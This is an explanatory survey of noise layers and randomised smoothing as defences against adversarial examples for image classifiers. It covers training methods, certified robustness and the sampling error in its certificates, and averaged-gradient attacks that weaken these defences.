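# Noise layers as a defence against adversarial examples, and the sampling error in their certificates

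## What is a noise layer, and what does averaging over it produce?

A noise layer is a step in a neural network that adds random numbers to the values passing through it. It can sit at the front of the network, where those values are the pixels of an image, or further in, where they are intermediate results. The layer draws new numbers on every run, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time, and the prediction comes from the average of the scores over many runs. Researchers developed the technique as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Most of this work and all the examples below deal with image classifiers.

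### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

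No defence can guarantee anything against an attacker who may change the image without limit, since that attacker could swap in a different picture. Researchers therefore give the attacker a budget, usually a maximum size for the change, as measured by a norm. Three norms matter here. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any pixel.

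In an image of four pixels, a change of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has a 1-norm of 0.7, a 2-norm of 0.5 and a maximum norm of 0.4. A change of (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) has norms of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. The two changes are equally large in the 2-norm, but the spread-out one is larger in the 1-norm and smaller in the maximum norm. A robustness figure is therefore almost meaningless without its norm. For real photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a 2-norm budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

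*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs, to explain why such small changes do damage. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n, while the maximum norm of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. If the attacker picked each direction by coin flip instead, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This small effect is part of why random noise is usable as a defence.

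In a neural network the gradient does the job that the weights do in the linear model. The gradient lists, for each pixel, how fast the network's loss (its measure of error) rises as that pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step along it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where x is the image, y its true label and L the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.

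Computing that gradient requires the network's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and also knows the defence. A query-only attacker can only submit images and read the output, which may be a full set of scores or only the winning label. Even so, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent query-only attacks typically succeed with fewer than a thousand queries. A noise layer complicates both kinds of attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a white-box attacker knows everything about the model but has to choose the change to the image before the defender draws the noise.

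The main alternative to noise is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as the nested problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where each loss is the worst that an attacker can cause within the budget. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, adversarial training cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained control networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, but the noise had little effect, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images. This result does not count against noise layers, because the controls had noise only in training,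 whereas a noise-layer defence also draws noise at prediction time and averages over it.

Adversarial training has improved a lot since then, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model correctly classified 93.6% of clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, and 75.28% of images attacked with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger photographs, one of the strong models used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack at half that budget.

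### The noisy network and its average

Cut a network in two at the place where the noise goes in. Call the part before the cut g, the rest h, and the random noise Z. The noisy network is then

A(x) = h(g(x) + Z)

If the noise is added directly to the pixels, g(x) = x. The output A(x) is a list of scores between 0 and 1, one per class, that add up to 1; A_k(x) is the score of class k. This notation is lightly simplified from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, whose system is called PixelDP. They draw Z from a Gaussian (bell-curve) or Laplace distribution centred on zero.

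A noise draw is one run of A with one random sample of the noise. The expected score of class k, written E[A_k(x)], is the exact average of A_k(x) over all possible noise values, weighted by their probability. The averaged classifier picks the class with the highest expected score. Because the expected scores are fixed for a given image, the averaged classifier always gives that image the same label, even though each run of A is random.

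Unfortunately no one can compute the expected score. The function h may involve millions of nonlinear operations, and there is no formula for its average over the noise. What one can do is run the network n times and take the mean:

Ê[A_k(x)] = (1/n) · (sum of the n scores for class k)

This is the Monte Carlo estimate. The gap between it and the expected score is the sampling error.

Here are five invented draws for one photograph of a cat.

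| Noise draw | Cat | Dog | Fox | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | cat |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | dog |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 | cat |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | fox |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | cat |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | cat |

A single run of the network could have given any of the three labels. The average varies less. The cat score has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across draws, and averaging divides that by the square root of the number of draws, which gives about 0.07 for five draws and about 0.007 for 500. The standard deviation never reaches zero, so five fresh draws would give a slightly different bottom row.

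A variant counts votes instead of averaging scores. Each draw votes for its top class, which here gives cat three votes out of five and the others one each. Cohen and colleagues use this variant with Gaussian noise on the pixels. They call it randomised smoothing, a name now commonly used for both versions. The notation above also covers voting if each draw gives its top class a score of 1 and every other class 0.

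One reason an average may be harder to attack than a single run is that random noise rarely produces adversarial examples. In the first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues found changes with an average size of 0.058 that reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. If they are right, an attacker may find a pocket and place the image in it, but the noise scatters the copies around that point and most of them land outside the pocket.

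The other reason holds however the errors are arranged. If an image is altered only slightly relative to the noise, the noisy copies of the original and altered versions largely overlap. h then receives nearly the same mixture in both cases, so its average output can't differ by much, whatever h does with the copies. When the noise enters after g, the change must be small relative to the noise once it has passed through g. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore ties the required amount of noise to the sensitivity of g, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. But more noise also removes more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

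### Three claims about robustness

People who say that a noise layer makes a network robust may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the network withstands the attacks tried on it so far. This is the weakest of the three claims, because the evidence is the network's accuracy under those attacks, and a different attack might succeed. Such evidence has a poor record. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that in all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. Those defences were all deterministic. Noise makes reliable testing even harder because it makes the attacker's gradients random as well.

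Or they may mean that, for this image, the exact averaged classifier provably gives the same class the highest expected score under every change whose norm is at most L, including changes made by attacks nobody has thought of yet. A statement of this kind is a certificate, and the largest L for which it holds is the certified radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe certificates as sound but not complete, which means that an image without one may still be safe. A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a model can be stably wrong, and that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate.

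The proof, however, concerns a classifier that nobody can run. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) notes that the theory assumes a genie who reveals the exact probabilities, and no such genie exists in practice. A user is therefore guaranteed only that, with a probability fixed in advance (99.9%, say), the expected scores are close enough to the computed averages for the certificate to hold. This guarantee comes from confidence bounds, which are limits, computed from the draws, that contain the true value with a stated probability. The remaining 0.1% is the failure probability, the chance that unlucky draws have produced a false certificate. It comes entirely from the sampling, and Lecuyer and colleagues point out that PixelDP's bounds on the exact average have no failure probability.

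Researchers summarise results on a test set with certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius or more. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomised smoothing with about 2,000 runs per image certified 70% of the images at a 2-norm radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified. For the same averaged classifier and budget, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy against the worst possible attack (barring unlucky draws), and accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds can be large, which makes it hard to tell whether the proof is too conservative or the attack too weak.

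In December 2017, Liu, Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "noise layer" in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*. They placed a noise layer before each convolution (the pattern-detecting layers of an image network) and tested the result against known attacks. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten draws. PixelDP followed in February 2018 and used the noise to prove a guarantee, using mathematics from differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in a database. In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues noted the resemblance to PixelDP and said that their own work had been public first. They thought robustness had more to do with regularisation and ensembles of models than with privacy.

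## How does training with noise inside the network make it harder to fool?

Random Self-Ensemble, a method by Liu and colleagues, adds a noise layer before every convolution and keeps it on during both training and prediction. Training with noise may produce weights that react less to small changes in the image, and drawing new noise at prediction time may mask the attacker's change or disrupt the attacker's search. Many papers report only the combined effect, so separating the two takes some care.

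### The algorithm

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick an image and its label from the training set.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise for every noise layer.
3. Run the noisy network and compute the loss for the correct label.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the noise as fixed, and adjust the weights.

To classify an image, the method adds up the class probabilities from n noise draws and picks the class with the largest total, which is the same class the Monte Carlo estimate would pick. On VGG16, a standard image network, Liu and colleagues used n = 50 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the pixels (on a scale of 0 to 1) and 0.1 before every later convolution. Computing time grows with n, but the method stores only one network, whereas an ordinary ensemble of 100 AlexNets at 240 MB each would take up 24 GB.

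### Why averaging does not ruin accuracy

Training lowers the average loss of single noisy runs, but the prediction comes from the averaged scores. Jensen's inequality connects the two. The loss for an image with label y is −log A_y(x), and because the function −log is convex (it curves upwards), the average of its values is never below its value at the average:

E[−log A_y(x)] ≥ −log E[A_y(x)]

Training minimises the left side, and the right side is the loss of the averaged classifier. The averaged classifier's loss is therefore at most the value that training reaches on the left side. The five cat scores from the earlier table (0.62, 0.35, 0.58, 0.30 and 0.65) give 0.741 on the left and 0.693 on the right, using natural logarithms.

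This argument explains why the averaged network stays accurate on clean images, but it doesn't apply to attacked ones. Liu and colleagues also weaken it by replacing the correct label on the right-hand side with whichever label has the highest averaged score. The inequality still holds, but it now bounds the network's confidence in its own answer, which can be high even when that answer is wrong.

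### Noise as a smoothness penalty

Their argument for robustness starts from a Taylor expansion. Collect all the noise values in a vector ε, treat the loss ℓ as a function of ε, and expand it around zero noise:

ℓ(ε) ≈ ℓ(0) + εᵀ∇ℓ(0) + ½ εᵀHε

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Now average over the noise. The linear term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the quadratic term, products of two different noise values also average to zero, while each squared value averages to σ², the variance. What remains is

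E[ℓ(ε)] ≈ ℓ(0) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

where the trace Tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives on the diagonal. Training with noise is then roughly the same as training without noise plus a penalty on curvature. Penalties of this kind are a form of regularisation, which means steering training towards smoother or simpler solutions.

Liu and colleagues then equate the curvature term with the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that the loss has anywhere. A small Lipschitz constant would limit the damage a small change can do. They assume that the loss is convex, which rules out negative curvature and makes the trace at least as large as the largest curvature in any direction. But a convex function can be steep without being curved. The function 5t is convex and has a Lipschitz constant of 5, yet its curvature is zero. The average of 5(t + ε) is 5t, so noise would not penalise a linear function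 like this one, however steep it was. The loss of a deep network is also not convex, so positive curvature in one direction can cancel negative curvature in another when they are summed in the trace.

The expansion is also accurate only when the noise is small. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on each of 3,072 pixel values, the typical noise vector has a 2-norm of about 11. In the same paper, distortions averaging 0.21 fooled the undefended network more than 99% of the time. The noise is about fifty times larger than that, so a second-order expansion around the clean image is unlikely to be accurate.

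A weaker version of the claim holds. With two classes, the usual logarithmic loss and a network made of piecewise-linear parts, such as VGG16, the trace is p(1 − p)·‖∇d‖² away from the kinks between the pieces. Here p is the probability of one class, d is the difference between the two raw scores, and ∇d is its gradient with respect to the noise. So small noise does penalise slope, but only near the training images, and mostly where the network is unsure, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

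### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. It searches for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′)

where g measures how far the correct class is still ahead. A larger c makes the attack more willing to accept distortion in return for a misclassification. The attack took the noise into account. At c = 0.03 Random Self-Ensemble classified 86.1% of the images correctly, against 8.9% for the undefended network and 47.9% for the best earlier defence in the comparison. At c = 0.2 it was down to 34.8%. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble and took about ten times as long to train.

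These numbers were striking at the time, but the choice of attack made the method look stronger than it was. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where a fresh noise draw can easily push the image back. The attacker can instead require the wrong class to win by a margin κ. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, varied this margin against two later noise methods. As κ went from 0 to 5, one method's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 0.8% and the other's from 83.6% to 34.8%. Some of that drop must come from the larger distortion that a margin requires.

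Projected gradient descent uses its whole budget instead of stopping at the decision boundary. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) reports that Random Self-Ensemble scores 40% under this attack with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, while plain adversarial training scores 46.1% on a different network.

Averaging 50 draws raised accuracy under weak and moderate attacks by about 8 percentage points compared with a single draw, but lowered it under very strong attacks (c above 1). Liu and colleagues suspect that most draws are wrong under such strong attacks, so the average is reliably wrong while a single draw may still be right by chance. Accuracy on clean images levelled off near ten draws, and even sooner with less noise.

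### Noise in training and noise in use

When Liu and colleagues added the noise layers to a conventionally trained network only at test time, its accuracy on clean images was about 20%. When they trained with noise and then switched it off for testing, the network did worse under weak attacks than one that used noise in both stages. Noise in training and noise at test time therefore both contribute, at least at this noise level.

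Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar threshold when noise was added to the weights instead of to the values passing through the network. Adding noise of size 0.01 only at test time barely reduced accuracy but did not make the network more robust. At 0.02, the network did no better than random guessing. A network trained with the noise tolerated 0.07 and became more robust, but lost some accuracy on clean inputs.

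Other experiments seem to show that noise works even if the network wasn't trained with it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) added noise to VGG19 only after it had been trained on ImageNet. They tried noise on the pixels, on the weights, and on both, as well as majority votes among up to 127 perturbed copies of the network. Noise on the pixels, the simplest option, worked best overall. With a standard deviation of about 4 brightness steps out of 255, it kept more than 98% of the originally correct answers and restored the correct answers for many attacked images.

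This is consistent with the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw, for two reasons. First, four brightness steps is about 0.016 on a scale of 0 to 1, about a twelfth of the noise in Random Self-Ensemble. Second, Potdevin and colleagues created their adversarial examples on the undefended network, so the attack did not account for noise. In the same easy setting, Dziedzic and Krishnan brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back from 0% to about 85% by adding noise to the pixels. Image compression and coarser colours did about as well, which suggests that any mild distortion, random or not, disrupts a finely tuned adversarial example. An attacker who knew about the distortion and had unlimited steps drove the accuracy back to 0%.

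### Letting the network learn its noise

Liu and colleagues chose their noise levels by hand. Parametric noise injection, the method of Rakin and colleagues, learns them along with the weights. By default it perturbs the weights of each layer:

ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is a weight, η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer, and α is a learned number that all weights in the layer share. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to α, treating the sampled η as a constant.

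On clean training images, noise mostly raises the loss, so gradient descent turns the noise down. After ordinary training of ResNet-20, a small image network, every α had shrunk from 0.25 to below 0.01, and accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack was zero. Adversarial training counteracts this because half the loss then comes from adversarial examples, on which more noise can help. The noise also has to be on while the training attack computes those examples. With the noise off at that step, one α grew to 5.856, nearly all the others stayed near zero, and accuracy under attack was only 18.1%. With it on, the early layers kept substantial noise, but α still fell below 0.01 in 12 of the 20 layers.

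Rakin and colleagues tested the same trained networks with the noise on and off. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, under a seven-step projected gradient descent attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Adversarial training without noise | Noise in training and in use | Noise in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
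| ResNet-20, four times wider | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

Adding noise during both training and use beats plain adversarial training by 3 to 7 points in these experiments. When the noise is turned off after training, the advantage disappears in six of the seven networks tested, all but ResNet-56. So training with noise mostly did not produce more robust weights than adversarial training alone would have. The gain came from the noise during use, which may have protected the image or may only have made the attacker's gradients less reliable.

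Rakin and colleagues argued against the second possibility. Their method showed none of the five common warning signs of unreliable gradients, and raising the number of attack steps to 100 did not break it. But they reported no attack that averaged gradients over several draws of the noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran such an attack on a hundred ImageNet classes. With a budget of 4/255, parametric noise injection raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6% under the ordinary attack, but when the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than that of the same network without noise.

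Popovic and colleagues also found that the noise raised accuracy on clean images, from 78.1% to 82.0%. This may be because noise weakens the attack used in training. The network would then train on easier adversarial examples, which should make it more accurate on clean images but less robust without the noise. ResNet-20 shows this combination when its noise is turned off. Its accuracy is 85.5% on clean images and 31.6% under attack, compared with 83.8% and 39.1% for plain adversarial training.

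Learn2Perturb, the method of Jeddi and colleagues, addresses the shrinking noise directly. It adds noise after each convolution and learns a separate standard deviation θ for each feature (each value the convolution outputs). Training alternates between updating the weights with the noise levels fixed and updating the noise levels with the weights fixed. A hard lower limit and an extra loss term, −√θ/τ, keep θ from going to zero. The extra term lowers the loss as θ grows, but τ increases during training, which weakens the term and lets the network settle. Jeddi and colleagues also use adversarial training.

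On an 18-layer ResNet, Learn2Perturb reached 56.1% under projected gradient descent, compared with 49.4% for parametric noise injection and 43.9% for plain adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was nearly the same as that of plain adversarial training. When the attacker averaged 80 draws per step, Learn2Perturb scored 53.3% and parametric noise injection 48.7%. The noise therefore kept most of its benefit in this test, which conflicts with what Popovic and colleagues found for parametric noise injection. The two tests used different datasets and networks, and Popovic and colleagues attacked harder in one respect, restarting each attack five times from random points and keeping the strongest result. All these scores are far below the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained model now reaches on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

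### Noise with a direction

In all the methods so far, each noise value is independent of the others. Correlated noise values can rise and fall together, so the noise is large in some directions and small in others. A covariance matrix describes this shape, but it has many separate entries to learn, 500,500 for 1,000 noise values. Colored noise injection, a 2020 method that perturbs the weights, uses backpropagation to learn a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one instead, which takes about 6,000 numbers at rank 5. Weight-covariance alignment followed in 2021. Popovic and colleagues list it among the methods whose developers relied on the five warning signs to rule out unreliable gradients. Parametric noise injection had passed the same test before it failed against averaging.

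In June 2026 Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried measuring the shape of the noise instead of learning it. Their inspiration was the visual cortex, where neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Recordings from mice had suggested that this variability might be largest in directions that do not matter for the task. They built an artificial counterpart in four steps:

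1. Train a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing.
2. Feed it clean and attacked versions of the training images, and record how the values at one layer differ between the two.
3. Compute the covariance of those differences and add Gaussian noise with that covariance at the same layer.
4. Freeze everything up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images with the noise on.

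The noise cannot shrink because its strength is fixed in advance. Preble and colleagues compared the full covariance with a diagonal version, which allows a different strength for each value but no correlation, and with equal noise on all values. They scaled all three to the same average variance, so any difference in accuracy comes only from the shape of the noise.

The shape of the noise greatly affected accuracy. Under AutoPGD, a self-tuning version of projected gradient descent, with a budget of 0.16, accuracy was 33% with the full covariance, 8% with the diagonal version, 4% with equal noise and 0% with no noise. Under Square, a query-only attack that uses no gradients, the accuracies were 75%, 71%, 59% and 6%, in the same order. A covariance measured from images with plain Gaussian noise worked about as well against the gradient-based attacks, so the benefit there doesn't seem to depend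 on the defender having seen the attack in advance. The covariance seems to help by capturing which directions at that layer react most to small changes in the image in general.

The result has limits. When the noise went into the first convolutional layer, the diagonal version was better against all but the strongest attacks. Strong noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training also did better, scoring 74% to 57% under projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.1. Preble and colleagues report no attack that averages over noise draws, so their gradient-based results are open to the same doubt as those for parametric noise injection. This doubt applies less to the Square results, although noisy answers can also mislead an attacker who can only query the network.

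### Noise that comes with the hardware

Some computer chips add noise to a network's calculations without being designed to. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory device and multiplies by passing current through it. This saves energy, but the results are imprecise because writing a weight leaves a small lasting error and every later calculation adds new fluctuations. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) used an IBM chip and CIFAR-10 to test whether this noise makes an image classifier harder to attack.

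Engineers already train networks for analog chips with simulated noise on the weights, so that the networks stay accurate on the chip. This allowed Lammie and colleagues to separate the effect of noise during training from its effect during use. The original network classified 88.4% of clean images correctly. The noise-trained network classified 87.8% correctly on ordinary digital hardware and 84.3% on the analog chip. They then measured how often an attack could change a correct answer to a wrong one. The noise-trained network was harder to attack than the original even on digital hardware, where no noise disturbed the attacker's gradients, and harder still on the chip.

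Training with noise therefore has some benefit of its own over ordinary training. The results of Rakin and colleagues are consistent with this, since their baseline already used adversarial training and noise mostly didn't improve on that. Some of the improvement on the chip may not come from randomness, because a fully deterministic digital version with weights rounded to 4 bits was also harder to attack than the unrounded noise-trained network.

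In simulations of the chip, noise on a layer's outputs protected better than noise on its weights when each lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Rakin and colleagues had found weight noise to be better, but they let training set the amount of noise and did not match the loss of clean accuracy. More surprisingly, errors fixed once, when the weights were written, protected about as well as noise redrawn during operation, although only redrawn noise is strictly a noise layer. This raises the question of whether the protection requires unpredictability.

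Lammie and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the chip. The attacker estimated the stored weights from 2,000 measurements per block of memory, then used these estimates to compute gradients in software. This attack worked better than attacking a simulation and transferring the result to the chip, but not as well as attacking the digital version.

Relying on this protection would be risky because it depends on imperfections that engineers are trying to remove. Lammie and colleagues expect it to weaken as the devices improve. The noise also changes over time. In their simulations, clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 80.9% within a week as the conductances drifted, while resistance to attack held steady or improved. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied how to keep networks accurate on noisy analog hardware when there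 is no attacker. Training with noise was the most effective of the methods compared, but only when the training noise matched the noise in use, and a change in temperature can break that match. Klein therefore varies the strength of the noise during training.

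## What happens when the attacker averages over the noise too?

Anyone who computes the gradient of a noisy network twice gets two different answers, because each run draws new noise. An attacker who follows one of them is raising the loss of a single run that the defender will never repeat. The more useful gradient is that of the expected loss, the exact average over all possible noise. The attacker can estimate it because

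∇ₓ E[L(A(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(A(x), y)]

The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient. The attacker therefore runs the network n times on the current image, computes a gradient each time and steps along the mean. This is the averaged-gradient attack, which most papers call expectation over transformation.

If the attacker averages the gradients from n noise draws, the typical error of the mean falls as 1/√n. Suppose the random error in a single gradient is ten times as long as μ, the true gradient of the expected loss. This can easily happen with 3,072 pixel values, because their small errors add up. In so many dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the cosine of the angle between the mean gradient and μ is about 1/√(1 + 100/n). This is 0.10 for one draw, 0.30 for ten, 0.71 for 100 and 0.95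 for 1,000. If the loss is roughly linear near the image and the budget is a 2-norm, the damage is proportional to this cosine, so an attacker who uses one draw does only about a tenth of the possible damage.

Attacks with many steps also average over the noise across steps. Each step draws fresh noise and the errors partly cancel, so 100 steps with one draw each use 100 draws in total. The number of draws per step is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps.

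### The first defences to fall

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or too noisy to follow. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Two of the six used randomness to obstruct the attacker.

Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with many steps, averaging ten gradients at each. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a maximum-norm budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

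The other defence enlarges the image by a small random amount and pads it at random. Its developers optimised their strongest attack against a small, fixed set of these resizing and padding patterns, and an ImageNet classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". Their attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

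Networks trained with Gaussian noise layers seemed more robust. When Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged ten gradients per step against Random Self-Ensemble, accuracy fell by about 10%, and further draws lowered it by less and less. This kind of noise may protect better, or the attack may have been too weak. Later work on random transformations shows how weak an averaged-gradient attack can be.

### The same defence at 71% and at 6%

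Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of changes to each image, such as blurring, added noise, rotation and colour shifts. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt it for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Some of the changes have no usable gradient, so BaRT's developers had used gradients from small networks trained to imitate the changes. An attack that averaged such gradients over random draws left BaRT with 52.3% accuracy, while using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced this to 25.2%. More draws would not have closed this gap, because averaging removes random errors but not errors that recur on every draw.

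Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defence they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and an automated search for the best settings. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over ten scoring runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack, averaging 10 draws | 61.1 | 85.5 |
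| Standard averaged-gradient attack | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Improved averaged-gradient attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

The improved attack differs from the standard one in three ways. First, it averages scores over the noise draws, as the defender does, whereas the standard attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The improved attack uses the raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, and then maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. Second, it gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's skip connections (shortcuts around blocks of layers). These two changes reduce the variance of the gradient. Third, it uses momentum, a running average of past gradients, so each step also uses information from earlier noise draws. On Imagenette, the momentum method without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum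 reduced it to 51%.

AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops at the first misclassification, which in a random network may come from a single unlucky draw of the noise. The improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. Adversarially trained networks without randomness scored 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same budgets, better than the tuned defence on both.

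A defence can therefore survive a standard averaged-gradient attack and still be almost worthless. Learn2Perturb's 53.3% accuracy against an attack using 80 draws per step may be too high for the same reason, although the better attack gained only 4 points on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the Learn2Perturb test.

### The angle between attack and prediction

Even an attacker with a perfect estimate of μ faces new noise at prediction time. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) analyses the mismatch between the draws the attacker uses to compute a change δ and the draws the defender uses to classify the altered image.

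Take a network whose scores are linear in the image. Let m be the lead of the correct class over some other class on the clean image, computed from the defender's draws. Let g be the gradient along which that lead shrinks fastest, and α the angle between g and δ. If both sets of draws classify the clean image correctly, the defender's prediction survives the attack exactly when, for every other class,

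‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos α < m

With a lead of 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.5, a perfectly aligned attack succeeds once its 2-norm reaches 0.6. At a cosine of 0.25, the attack needs a 2-norm of 2.4, and at a cosine of zero or less, it fails at any size. Real networks are not linear, but in tests on Fashion-MNIST, the share of images that met this condition was close to the true accuracy under small attacks.

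Däubener and Fischer measured how much an attacker gains from more draws. They tested one-step attacks with 1 to as many as 1,000 draws on networks with noise on the pixels, random weights or random dropout (values switched off at random). More draws generally increased the cosine and lowered accuracy, with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an adversarially trained network with random weights in its last layer had accuracies of 48.0%, 45.0% and 43.9% against attacks with 1, 5 and 10 draws, while the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and 0.27. They found the same pattern with 100-step attacks on the networks where they tried them.

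The defender's number of draws mattered much less. For a Fashion-MNIST network with pixel noise of variance 0.1, accuracy under a 100-draw attack was 40.6% with one prediction draw and 39.7% with 100. Accuracy on clean images rose from 85.8% to 88.3%.

### Does the defender's noise leave a lasting advantage?

Däubener and Fischer conclude that the attacker can reduce the effect of randomness by taking more draws but can never cancel it. They argue that even with infinitely many draws, the expected angle stays above zero because the defender's gradient is still random.

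They are right about the angle, but the condition above contains the product of the cosine and the gradient's length. Their own calculation shows what happens to that product on average. Because the attacker's and defender's draws are independent,

E[‖g‖ · cos α] = μ · E[u]

where u is the attack direction scaled to length 1, and μ is now the expected value of g. The right side does not depend on how many draws the defender uses, which is how they explain the near-constant accuracy. Now let the attacker's number of draws grow without limit. The direction u approaches that of μ, and the right side approaches ‖μ‖. That is the effect of the best possible attack on the exact averaged classifier, so in the linear case the defender's noise doesn't reduce the expected damage at all.

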